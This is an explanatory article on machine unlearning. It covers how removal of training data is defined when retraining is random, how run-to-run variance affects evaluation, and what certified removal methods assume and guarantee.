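# What counts as evidence that a model no longer contains something when retraining is itself random

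## What removal means and why retraining gives many answers

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015. Much of the early work responded to Article 17 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have organisations erase their personal data. Researchers commonly take that right to cover models trained on the data, though how far it does is still debated. Artists and publishers now want copyrighted works removed too, developers want to remove poisoned or mislabelled data, and safety researchers want to remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

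A database administrator can check directly that a deleted row is gone, but a trained model allows no comparable check. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can cleanly find and cut out a single training example from a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Evidence of removal therefore usually comes from comparing the model with one retrained from scratch without the data. But training involves chance, so repeating the same recipe on the same data gives a different model, and the proper comparison is with the whole population of models that retraining could produce.

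### Influence, knowledge and capability

A person who wants to remove something from a model may mean the influence of particular training examples, a body of knowledge, or a capability. Bogen and colleagues distinguish similarly between information in the training data, information that can be derived from patterns in that data, and higher-order concepts such as a skill. They concede that the boundary between derived information and a skill is loose. Training examples are sharply distinct from the other two categories, and most of the confusion arises when people switch between removing examples and removing knowledge or a capability without noticing.

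Removing the influence of particular copies of a text can leave some of its content in the model. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text. They collected the 50-token passages that each model could finish word for word when given the first half, deleted those passages from the data, and trained again from scratch. The deleted copies had no influence on the new models, which never saw them, but the models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted passages verbatim. Much of this happened because near-duplicates had slipped past the filter. When the researchers deleted every window of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target passage, the figure fell to about 1%, and what remained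 was largely predictable material such as counting in Roman numerals.

The same is true of images. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on images under Creative Commons licences. Some of these are holiday snapshots in which Mickey Mouse appears, and Bogen and colleagues show that the model can generate a recognisable Mickey Mouse without having trained on any of Disney's own unlicensed pictures.

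A model can also lose knowledge from its training data but keep a capability it gained from that data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, imagine a developer who trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and must now remove them. The developer could teach the model to refuse every question in that dataset. The model would pass a test made up of only those questions, but it could still use the skill it learned from the traces to solve other kinds of hard problems. If a model trained without the traces would lack that skill, the developer has to remove the skill too.

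A model can also lose an ability while its training examples still influence it. For example, a developer could train a model until it can no longer write a working computer exploit, yet the model might still recite pages of the hacking manual it learned from. WMDP, a widely used benchmark, measures how well a model answers questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A low score is evidence about the model's ability in those fields. It cannot show that any training examples have lost their influence, because the benchmark is not tied to a particular set of them.

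Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, illustrate the difference with a toy dataset of shapes. Someone asks for the removal of two circles and one star. A model trained without these three shapes still classifies the two circles correctly because many other circles remain in the data, but it misclassifies the star because few other stars remain. This is the right result if the aim was to undo the effect of the three examples, but not if it was to remove the concept of a circle. They call the narrow aim "untraining" and would reserve "unlearning" for the broad one. Yoon and colleagues want to use "machine unlearning" only for the narrow aim and find other words for the rest. Both groups accept the distinction, and the narrow aim is the one with an established mathematical definition.

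One can at least imagine training a model without any example of a given concept, but for some capabilities there is no natural subset of the data to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a vision model's ability to detect edges, which may draw on almost every image in the dataset.

### The models in the comparison

The original model is the one a developer trains on the full dataset. The forget set contains the training examples whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set contains all the others. A retrained model is one the developer trains from scratch on the retain set alone. An unlearned model is one the developer makes by modifying the original model, usually with a short period of further training, in the hope of getting the same result as retraining with a fraction of the computation.

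*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 that used a realistic version of this set-up. The original model guessed people's ages from photos of their faces. Some of those people then asked for their photos to be deleted, and the competitors had to remove the photos' influence in roughly a fifth of the time that retraining would take. A retrained model can judge the age of a face it has never seen, so a properly unlearned model should still judge the deleted faces about as well as a retrained one does, and no better.

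### Where the randomness comes from

The phrase "the retrained model" is misleading because retraining can produce many different models. Training is random at several points. Before it begins, a program fills the network with random initial weights. During training, it shuffles the examples and feeds them to the network in small batches. Each batch adjusts the weights, so the order affects the result. In image work, the program also applies data augmentation, which means cropping or flipping each picture at random to get more varied examples from the same dataset. Some networks add other random operations, such as dropout, which switches off random units at each step.

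Programmers control these choices with a training seed, a number from which the computer generates all its "random" values. Two runs with the same seed do not always give identical models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports identical models when the initial weights, the data order and the augmentation were all fixed. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), the differences between runs vanished on an ordinary processor (CPU). But on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip on which most large models train, the weights of two runs set up identically diverged within 100 steps.

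The variation arises because computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits computes 100 + 0.4 and rounds to 100, then adds another 0.4 and again gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits a long sum among many parallel workers and may add their results in whatever order they arrive.

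The errors are tiny, but training magnifies them. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent and got a measurably different model. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, confirmed that a small change to one weight early in training makes otherwise identical runs diverge, and found that this sensitivity fades quickly as training continues. How far apart the finished models are depends on what one measures.

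Engineers can switch the hardware randomness off. Summers and Dinneen did so for their GPU library and lost about 15% in speed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes deterministic routines for training a very large model with little loss of performance. Determinism helps with debugging, but it doesn't give retraining a single answer, because someone still has to choose the seed, and no seed is more correct than another. Reusing the original model's seed doesn't make the runs match either, because once some examples are missing, the same seed generally shuffles the rest into different batches.

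Most unlearning methods train on shuffled batches, so their results depend on the unlearning seed as well as the training seed. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) therefore treats the output of unlearning as a random variable, like the output of training.

Even the influence of one example must therefore be described in probabilities. Feldman's memorization score, which Triantafillou and colleagues use to explain the toy shapes, is the probability that a model classifies an example as labelled when the example was in the training data, minus the same probability when it was not. Both probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. A photo of a cat that someone mislabelled "chair" scores close to 1, since only a model trained on it will classify that cat as a chair. A typical circle among many circles scores close to 0. If it also has little effect on the model's other predictions, removing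 its influence requires almost no change to the original model.

### Equality in distribution

Running a training procedure *A* on the full dataset *D* produces a model *A*(*D*), which is a random draw from the models that training on *D* can produce. An unlearning method *U* then turns *A*(*D*) into *U*(*A*(*D*), *F*), where *F* is the forget set. Exact unlearning, the strictest definition of success, requires *U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) to have the same distribution as *A*(*D*∖*F*), the model retrained on the retain set *D*∖*F*. This means every possible model must be as likely to come out of unlearning as out of retraining. Retraining from scratch meets this requirement trivially. For deep networks, the only known ways to meet it involve retraining at least part of the model.

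Most methods aim for something looser, which borrows its form from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a computation reveals about any one person's data. An unlearning method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set *B* of possible models,

Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) ∈ *B*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*D*∖*F*) ∈ *B*] + δ

Pr[*A*(*D*∖*F*) ∈ *B*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) ∈ *B*] + δ

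Pr stands for probability over all the random choices in training and unlearning. The set *B* can be any collection of models, for instance all those that are very confident about a deleted photo. The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0 the factor e^ε equals 1 and allows no difference; at ε = 0.1 it is about 1.105, so one probability may exceed the other by about a tenth; at ε = 1 it is about 2.7. The number δ (delta) is a small extra allowance for rare events. Without it, a kind of model that retraining produces once in a billion runs and unlearning once in a million would break the bound, even though such models are too rare for anyone to notice.

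Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and 2% of retrained models are very confident about the photo. Then at most 1.105 × 2% + 1%, or about 3.2%, of unlearned models may be very confident about it. The second inequality swaps the retrained and unlearned models, so a method cannot pass by producing only a narrow selection of the models that retraining would give. In exact unlearning, ε and δ are both zero.

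The usual definition requires the bound to hold for every dataset and every forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues required it to hold only for one fixed dataset and forget set in their competition, and they describe this as a weaker definition. Nearly all experimental evidence is of this weaker kind, because it covers only the forget sets that researchers tested.

In every version, the definition applies to a procedure, not to an individual set of weights. A method that ignores its input and always returns the same stored model, trained only on the retain set, fails the definition badly, even though the forgotten examples never affected those weights. It fails because it returns that model with certainty, while retraining would almost never produce exactly the same weights. Matching the retraining distribution therefore guarantees that the influence is gone, but it is a stricter condition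 than removing the influence requires.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) also conclude, in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, that unlearning is well defined only for the algorithm. Different batches of examples can push the weights in almost the same direction, so training with a certain example and training without it can produce practically the same weights. They compare this to a castle built from Lego bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants a brick back, nobody can tell by looking at the castle whose brick is in the wall.

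The definition also doesn't specify *A*, the training recipe that supplies the reference distribution. Researchers disagree about which recipe to use, and *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) calls the choice "somewhat arbitrary."

### What a test can show

Researchers can't directly compare two distributions over billions of weights, so they try to tell the two kinds of model apart by their outputs. Many of their tools come from membership inference, which means guessing from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, so the simplest version is to guess "member" when confidence is high. In unlearning, the attacker tries to distinguish forgotten examples from examples the model never saw. If the attacker does no better than chance, that is evidence that the forgotten examples'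 influence has shrunk, but the model may still have the knowledge they contained because it learned the same thing from other examples in the retain set.

Statisticians treat such questions as a choice between hypotheses. They keep the null hypothesis unless the data provide strong evidence against it. Here, the null hypothesis is typically that unlearned and retrained models come from the same distribution. A false positive occurs when the tester rejects a true null hypothesis and reports a difference that does not exist. A false negative occurs when the tester misses a real difference. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real difference, or one minus the false negative rate.

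(ε, δ)-unlearning has an exact meaning in these terms. Let the tester receive one model and guess whether it came from unlearning or from retraining, and let FPR and FNR be the two error rates. Triantafillou and colleagues adapt a theorem from differential privacy to show that every possible test must obey

FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ  and  FNR + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ

If ε and δ are both zero, the error rates must add up to at least 1, so no test can do better than a coin toss. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a test that makes both kinds of error equally often is wrong at least 47% of the time. Researchers can also use the theorem in reverse to estimate ε from the error rates they observe.

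The bound covers all possible tests, but an experiment covers only the few that somebody ran. A successful attack therefore shows that the distributions differ by at least a certain amount, but a failed attack does not limit how much they could differ. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a weak attacker's failure carries little information, so they scored each method against the strongest attack they could find within a fixed family. Georgiev and colleagues note that if unlearning damages a model so badly that it answers at random, the model will pass a test that compares only forgotten and unseen examples, because it treats both alike.

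Small samples can also make removal look successful when it isn't. Suppose retrained models average 2 on some measure and unlearned models average 2.5, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. With ten models of each kind, a standard test with a 5% false positive rate detects this gap only about one time in five. With a hundred of each, it detects the gap about 94% of the time. The small experiment will therefore probably find "no significant difference" whether or not the influence is gone. A more useful report would state how large a gap the data still allow. With ten models of each kind, even if the two averages were equal, the usual 95% interval would include true gaps of almost 0.9 in either direction.

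### One photo and one model

In practice an auditor often has only one unlearned model to examine. Suppose the forget set contains a photo, and the auditor measures each model's margin on it, meaning how strongly the model favours the correct class over the others. The auditor has trained enough models to know the typical values. Retrained models' margins follow a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The margins of original models, which trained on the photo, have mean 5 and standard deviation 1. The unlearned model's margin is 3.

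We can weigh this score with the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the score is under each explanation. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test between two fully specified hypotheses has more power at a given false positive rate than one based on this ratio. A score of 3 is one standard deviation above the retrained mean, where the height of the curve is 0.242, and two standard deviations below the original mean, where the height is 0.054. Dividing the first height by the second shows that the score favours "like a retrained model" over "like an original model" by about 4.5 to 1.

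That is weak evidence. An auditor who started with even odds should now be about 82% confident that the model belongs with the retrained ones. One who started with 3 to 1 odds that the unlearning had done nothing should be only 60% confident. About one untouched original model in 44 scores 3 or lower by chance, so a developer with fifty original models could probably find one that scores this low without unlearning anything. More photos would help, but less than multiplying the evidence from each photo would suggest, because all the margins come from the same model and may rise and fall together.

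The ratio also compares only two explanations, and an unlearned model may fit neither. A method could lower the margin on each forgotten photo until it reaches 3 and then stop. Every model it produced would score close to 3, while only about one in twenty retrained models scores within 0.1 of that value. An auditor with a hundred unlearned models could therefore easily distinguish them from retrained ones, but a single model with a score of 3 gives the same ratio of 4.5 to 1 as before.

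## How much retrained and unlearned models vary from run to run

Measuring how much retrained models vary requires training many of them. Most experiments that do this use ordinary training, with nothing removed. In these experiments, changing the training seed usually has little effect on a model's average accuracy but changes its answers to individual questions a lot.

### Steady averages and changing answers

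Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten classes, and changed only the random choices between runs. The models averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Results on single images were much less predictable. Only 36.2% of the models classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly.

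The average stays steady because the errors are almost independent. If success on the first image had no bearing on success on the second, 36.2% × 60.7%, or 21.97%, of the models would get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%. Over a large test set, independent errors mostly cancel out. If *p*ᵢ is the share of runs that classify image *i* correctly, then accuracy on *n* images has a standard deviation of

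√(Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)) / *n*

For this test set the formula gives 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149.

Jordan also checked whether some seeds are better than others. The quarter of the models that did best on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Jordan estimated that the models' accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar photos. Different seeds therefore give models of nearly equal quality that fail on different images.

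A retrained model hasn't trained on the forgotten examples, so they are effectively test images, and its accuracy on them can vary widely from run to run if the forget set is small. Suppose such a model has an 80% chance of classifying each of 25 forgotten photos correctly. If the errors are independent, its accuracy on those photos has a standard deviation of 8 points, so scores of 72% and 88% are both ordinary. With 2,500 photos, the standard deviation falls to 0.8 points.

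Jordan's result has exceptions. Models trained for 4 passes through the data instead of 64 did differ in quality, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.52 points. Copies of BERT-large, an early language model, also differed after brief further training on a paraphrase task, with a standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base. Most unlearning methods train only briefly too, so unlearned models may well vary more than fully trained classifiers. Variation was larger on images unlike the training data. For classifiers trained on ordinary photos, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on similar photos and 0.257 on sketches.

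Language models also vary with the random seed used in pretraining. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT-base from scratch with 25 seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times per task. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, two fine-tuned models agreed on 93.6% of questions if they came from the same pretrained copy and 90.1% if they came from different ones. On trick questions that models tend to get wrong if they rely on words the sentences share, agreement fell to 88.3% for the same copy and 81.9% for different ones, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

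*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Agreement on individual answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, settled at about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If two models would agree by chance on a quarter of the questions, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on about 62%.

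Two of the fifty runs were outliers. Both were among the ten runs at the largest size, and in both the training loss had suddenly spiked. At that rate, someone who trained three models of that size would see no outliers about half the time, so a small reference sample can make retraining look more uniform than it is.

Changing only the random seed used for fine-tuning can also change a model's answers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) reports results for one pretrained model fine-tuned with five seeds. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, but two seeds gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. On a smaller inference dataset, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 18 points.

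There is less evidence for larger models. *ReScraper* (2026) reports an average benchmark score of 0.154 with a standard deviation of 0.004 for five pretraining runs at 400 million parameters, its smallest scale. In contrast, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly over eight seeds at 1.3 billion parameters, even when the data order stayed the same. *Signal and Noise* (2025) considers repeated training too expensive for large models, so it measures the fluctuation between the last few saved versions of a single run. This measurement can't show what a different seed would have produced.

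### Unlearning from many original models

*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 unlearning methods on image classifiers. For each of nine pairings of dataset and architecture, it used ten original models trained with different seeds. The same method with the same settings could do well on one original model and worse on another. In at least one pairing, six of the 18 methods failed to produce a usable model from every original.

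Cadet and colleagues also ran a simple membership inference attack on retrained models, which used the loss on each image (how badly the model predicted the correct label) to tell forgotten images from test images. Neither set was in the retrained models' training data, and the attack was right only about half the time. But it correctly identified the same 10% of forgotten images in all ten retrained models. Random guessing would do this for only about 0.1% of them. Some images are probably easy or hard for every model, whatever its seed. So if an attack repeatedly identifies a forgotten image in unlearned models, an auditor has to check whether it also does so in retrained ones.

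Researchers commonly run an unlearning method several times from a single original model and report the spread of the results. For example, *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports small deviations over three unlearning seeds and concludes that the results are a property of the method. *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this practice captures the real variation.

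The experiments used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and CIFAR-20, which merges those into 20 broader ones. Each unlearning method was run ten times on each of 75 trained original models, producing 750 unlearned models per method and forgotten class. Some tasks involved removing a whole class, while others involved removing a sub-class, such as pictures of the sea, from a broader class.

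The main measure was forget accuracy, a model's accuracy on test images of the forgotten class. Retain accuracy is its accuracy on test images of the remaining classes. Because the test images were never in the training data, forget accuracy measures whether a model can still recognise the class, not whether particular training photos still influence it.

The four unlearning methods work differently. Random Labels trains the model on the images to be forgotten (the forget set) with wrong labels. Bad Teacher trains it to imitate an untrained network on the forget set and the original model on everything else. UNSIR first damages the model with noise designed to disrupt the forgotten class, then repairs it with retained images. Without further training, SSD shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the rest of the data.

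### Separating the two sources of variation

Suppose an experimenter trains *I* original models and unlearns each one *J* times. Call the score of the *j*th unlearned model from the *i*th original *Z*ᵢⱼ. It has three parts:

*Z*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢⱼ

Here μ is the method's average score over all seeds. The term *a*ᵢ is the average score of models from original *i* minus μ, and its variance is σ²train. The term *b*ᵢⱼ is what the unlearning seed adds, and its average variance is σ²unlearn.

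Now take the mean of the *J* scores from one original model. The *b* terms partly cancel, so their contribution to the variance shrinks to σ²unlearn / *J*. The term *a*ᵢ is the same in all *J* scores and does not shrink at all. Averaging over *I* independently trained originals then divides everything by *I*:

var = (σ²train + σ²unlearn / *J*) / *I*

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the experiment's average and μ.

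Lanyon and colleagues estimated how much UNSIR's forget accuracy on whole classes varies with the random seeds. The variance was about 38.6 squared percentage points from the training seed (σ²train) and about 22.9 from the unlearning seed (σ²unlearn). If an experiment unlearns one original model with ten different seeds, the standard error of the mean is √(38.6 + 22.9/10), or about 6.4 points, and more unlearning seeds cannot bring it below 6.2. Training ten original models and unlearning each once also produces ten unlearned models, but the standard error is √((38.6 + 22.9)/10), or about 2.5 points.

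The experimenter with one original model would also have no warning of this. The ten scores would typically have a standard deviation of about 4.8 points, giving an estimated standard error of 4.8 / √10, or 1.5 points, which is less than a quarter of the true figure. Lanyon and colleagues add that using a single original can also make the estimate too large, because some originals happen to give unusually scattered results.

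The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from the training seed:

ICC = σ²train / (σ²train + σ²unlearn)

The ICC is also the correlation between the scores of two unlearned models from the same original. An ICC of 0 means such models are no more alike than unlearned models from different originals, and an ICC of 1 means the unlearning seed makes no difference. The UNSIR averages give 38.6 / 61.5, or about 0.63. Lanyon and colleagues report 0.516 because they calculated the ratio for each forgotten class and then averaged the ratios, which gives less weight to the most variable classes. At 0.63, ten unlearned models from one original give as precise an estimate of the method's average as 1.5 independent models.

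### How many seeds an experiment needs

Lanyon and colleagues used the formula to calculate how many seeds would give a 95% confidence interval of a chosen width. The table gives the number of seeds for an interval of plus or minus one point on forget accuracy in the sub-class tasks, averaged over five sub-classes.

| Method | σ²train | σ²unlearn | ICC | Training seeds | Unlearning seeds for each |
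|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, original code | 6.2 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 27 | 1 |
| SSD, deterministic | 295.1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1,134 | 1 |
| Bad Teacher | 7.6 | 12.0 | 0.39 | 43 | 4 |
| UNSIR | 32.2 | 27.7 | 0.48 | 160 | 3 |
| Random Labels | 7.2 | 43.4 | 0.18 | 56 | 5 |

Estimating forget accuracy precisely takes far more training seeds than most studies use, and halving the width of the interval requires about four times as many models. Retain accuracy takes fewer seeds. UNSIR needs only five training seeds with two unlearning seeds each, and Random Labels needs one training seed with four unlearning seeds. Part of the difference comes from the number of test images. CIFAR-100 has only 100 per class, and by Jordan's formula, independent errors on 100 images can alone produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points.

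For Random Labels, most of the variation in forget accuracy came from the unlearning seed rather than the training seed, presumably because each run assigns new wrong labels. Averages over sub-classes can also hide large differences between them. SSD's original code has a mean σ²train of 6.2 with a standard deviation of 13.8 across the five sub-classes, which is possible only if nearly all the variation came from one of them. Testing only one of the other four would have made SSD look stable.

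Researchers had usually run SSD only once because it is supposed to be deterministic. Lanyon and colleagues found that the original code calculates each weight's importance from shuffled batches, so the result depends slightly on the unlearning seed. They wrote a version that removes this dependence. Across training seeds, its retain accuracy was much steadier than the original code's, but its forget accuracy had a standard deviation of about 17 points. They had not tuned the new version's settings, so these figures may not reflect its best performance. Still, they illustrate that a deterministic unlearning method can give very different results depending on the original model it is applied to.

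Cost affects the best mix of seeds. If training an original model costs *c*train and one round of unlearning and testing costs *c*unlearn, the cheapest design for a given precision has about

*J* = √((*c*train / *c*unlearn) × (σ²unlearn / σ²train))

unlearning seeds per original. With UNSIR's whole-class figures and training five times as expensive as unlearning, *J* is about 1.7. If training costs a thousand times as much, *J* rises to about 24. Expensive training is thus a good reason to unlearn each original more often, but it cannot make a single original sufficient. To estimate UNSIR's average to within one point, an experimenter would need about 150 originals however many times they unlearned each one.

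A developer who needs to unlearn something from only one model can repeat the unlearning on that model to estimate what the next attempt will produce. Published averages call for more caution, since a single UNSIR model is typically almost 8 points from the method's mean. Tests on one original model also cannot establish (ε, δ)-unlearning, which covers all training seeds.

Newer studies also find that methods differ in stability. *Unmerge* (2026) repeated an image experiment with three seeds that changed only the initial weights. The standard deviations of its own methods were 1.7 to 4.5 times smaller than those of two established methods. With only three seeds, the exact ratios are uncertain.

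### Search rankings and language models

Lanyon and colleagues repeated the comparison on a system that ranks search results. Ten simulated clients trained a shared linear model on 1,692 queries, using simulated clicks as feedback. In the main scenario, three of the clients sent corrupted updates, and the unlearning methods had to remove their influence. Ranking quality varied much more across ten training seeds with one unlearning seed each than across ten unlearning seeds with one training seed, for all three models of how users click. Some of the extra variation may come from the clicks, which are also random.

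Their language-model experiment was smaller. They used five training seeds to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors, then applied several methods to unlearn 1% of the material. Some methods, including gradient ascent (training that deliberately increases the model's error on the forget set), gave results across nearly the full range of both benchmark scores, which measure general usefulness and the quality of forgetting.

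The forgetting score is hard to interpret because it is a p-value from a test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. If the test's assumptions hold and the two distributions are identical, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Forgetting scores could therefore vary widely even among successful models. The spread in usefulness is better evidence that the seed matters. However, each original model was unlearned with only one seed, so the experiment cannot separate variation between the originals from variation between unlearning runs. All five originals also started from the same pretrained weights.

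Seed effects on this benchmark can also be small. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested an addition to an existing method on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with three training seeds. The addition raised the overall unlearning score by 0.100, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The paper compared the two versions under the same seeds, which removes any variation they share. Finding out which of two methods is better may therefore require fewer seeds than measuring how close either comes to retraining.

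### Retrained models usually vary less

In the image experiments of Lanyon and colleagues, accuracy usually varied less among retrained models than among unlearned ones. When the forgotten data is a whole class, this is partly because a model that never trained on a class almost never predicts it, so its forget accuracy stays near zero under every seed. The comparison is more informative for retain accuracy and for forgotten sub-classes, where a model retrained without pictures of the sea can still place one in the right broader class.

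Unlearning may amplify small differences between original models. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated unlearning on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with four seeds. The models' predictions on the forgotten material stayed close for the first few steps, then steadily diverged.

If unlearned models vary more from run to run than retrained ones, that is evidence against the unlearning method, because equality in distribution requires the same spread as well as the same average. Suppose retrained models have a mean forget accuracy of 20% with a standard deviation of 2 points, while unlearned models have the same mean with a standard deviation of 8. If both follow bell curves, about 62% of unlearned models fall outside the range from 16% to 24%, compared with under 5% of retrained ones. With δ at 0.01, this gap rules out any ε below about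 2.6.

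## Proofs and training records as evidence of removal

When a model passes a test, we learn only that this test found no difference. A proof about the procedure that produced the model can cover every possible test. But its guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true and the developer actually ran the procedure, so an outsider also needs a trustworthy record of what the developer did.

### Hiding the gap with noise

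Certified unlearning means unlearning with a proof that the method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning. In most certified methods, the developer first moves the original model's weights towards the retrained weights and proves that the remaining distance is at most some number Δ. The developer then adds enough random noise to every weight that an observer can't tell whether the noise was added to the moved weights or to the retrained ones.

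The noise is necessary even when the gap is tiny. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a linear model that has a separate weight for each training example. If an example is missing from the data, its weight is exactly zero. A removal method that shrinks the weight to 0.001 brings the model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees the non-zero weight knows that the example was once there.

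For noise that follows a bell curve, a standard result from differential privacy gives a sufficient standard deviation for each weight when ε is below 1:

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

Suppose the two sets of weights are at most 0.01 apart in straight-line distance, and the developer wants ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. Then 1.25/δ is 125,000, and its natural logarithm is about 11.74. Doubling this and taking the square root gives about 4.84, so the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation σ of 0.01 × 4.84 / 0.5, or about 0.097, which is nearly ten times that maximum distance.

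An observer who knows both starting points does best by looking along the line that joins them, because the noise is the same for both in every other direction. Along this line, the possible results form two bell curves whose centres are only about a tenth of a standard deviation apart, so a test that makes both kinds of error equally often would be wrong about 48% of the time. The values of ε and δ alone guarantee only that this error rate is at least about 38%. The actual rate is higher because δ is so small that the noise must also hide the gap in the far tails of the curves.

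### What each method assumes

Bounding the gap is the hard part, and early methods needed strong assumptions to do it. In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) were the first to define deletion for randomised learning as equality in distribution. They achieved it exactly, without adding noise, for k-means, a method that sorts data into *k* clusters and represents each by its average point.

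They rounded the averages to a randomly positioned grid. If all data lie between 0 and 1, removing one point from a cluster of 10,000 moves each coordinate of the average by at most about 0.0001. On a grid with a spacing of 0.01, this changes a given rounded coordinate at most about 1% of the time. The developer checks saved records to see whether the deletion would have changed any rounded value, and retrains only if it would have. Over a series of deletions on six datasets, their two algorithms were on average more than 100 times faster than rerunning ordinary k-means.

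Guo and colleagues studied linear models such as logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The loss of such a model is convex, or bowl-shaped, and a penalty on large weights gives it exactly one lowest point. Unlike with deep networks, every retraining run on the same loss therefore approaches the same weights, whatever the training seed, so the gap has a clear meaning.

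To remove an example, the developer takes a Newton step, which moves the weights to where the loss would be lowest if it were exactly quadratic. In least-squares regression the loss is quadratic, so the step lands on the retrained weights and needs no noise. In logistic regression a small error remains. Guo and colleagues measure this error by the slope of the loss at the new weights and prove that the slope is at most 1/(λ²(*n* − 1)), where *n* is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. They hide the error with a random term that the developer adds to the loss during the original training, so the developer has to prepare for removals in advance. Errors can also add up across removals, so a fixed amount of noise covers only a limited number of them.

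One Newton step is too inaccurate when the number of weights grows along with the number of examples. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that a single step then needs enough noise to damage the rest of the model, even when only one example is deleted. A second step reduces the required noise from order 1/√*n* to order 1/*n*.

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) used ordinary gradient steps on the retained data, followed by Gaussian noise. Its simplest result assumes that the loss is smooth, so that its slope changes gradually, and strongly convex, so that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a minimum amount. Each step then shrinks the distance to the lowest point by at least a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 10%, 44 steps reduce the distance at least a hundredfold. The developer can therefore calculate in advance how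 many steps a given Δ requires.

Some deletion methods keep a private copy of the weights, without added noise, as the starting point for the next deletion. Only the published model then satisfies the guarantee, so an inspector with access to the developer's servers could still find traces of the deleted data in the private copy.

Neel's methods need the retained data at every deletion. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, showed that a stored summary can replace that data when the loss is convex. The simplest case is an average. If 100 numbers have a mean of 5 and someone withdraws the number 14.9, we can calculate the new mean as (500 − 14.9)/99, or 4.9, without looking up the other 99 numbers. Sekhari and colleagues do something similar for models with *d* weights and *n* examples, and prove that the model stays accurate on new data after up to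 about *n*/*d*^(1/4) deletions. Methods that rely on differential privacy alone can guarantee this for only about *n*/√*d* deletions. With 10,000 weights, the difference is tenfold, ignoring constants.

For some learners, no unlearning method can guarantee the correct result for every dataset without the retained data or some summary of it. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) gives the example of a program that learns a threshold by returning the smallest positive example. The positive examples 3, 5 and 8 give a threshold of 3, and so do 3, 7 and 8. Deleting the 3 changes the correct threshold to 5 in the first case and 7 in the second. An unlearning method that receives only the model and the deleted example gets identical input in both cases, so it cannot be right in both.

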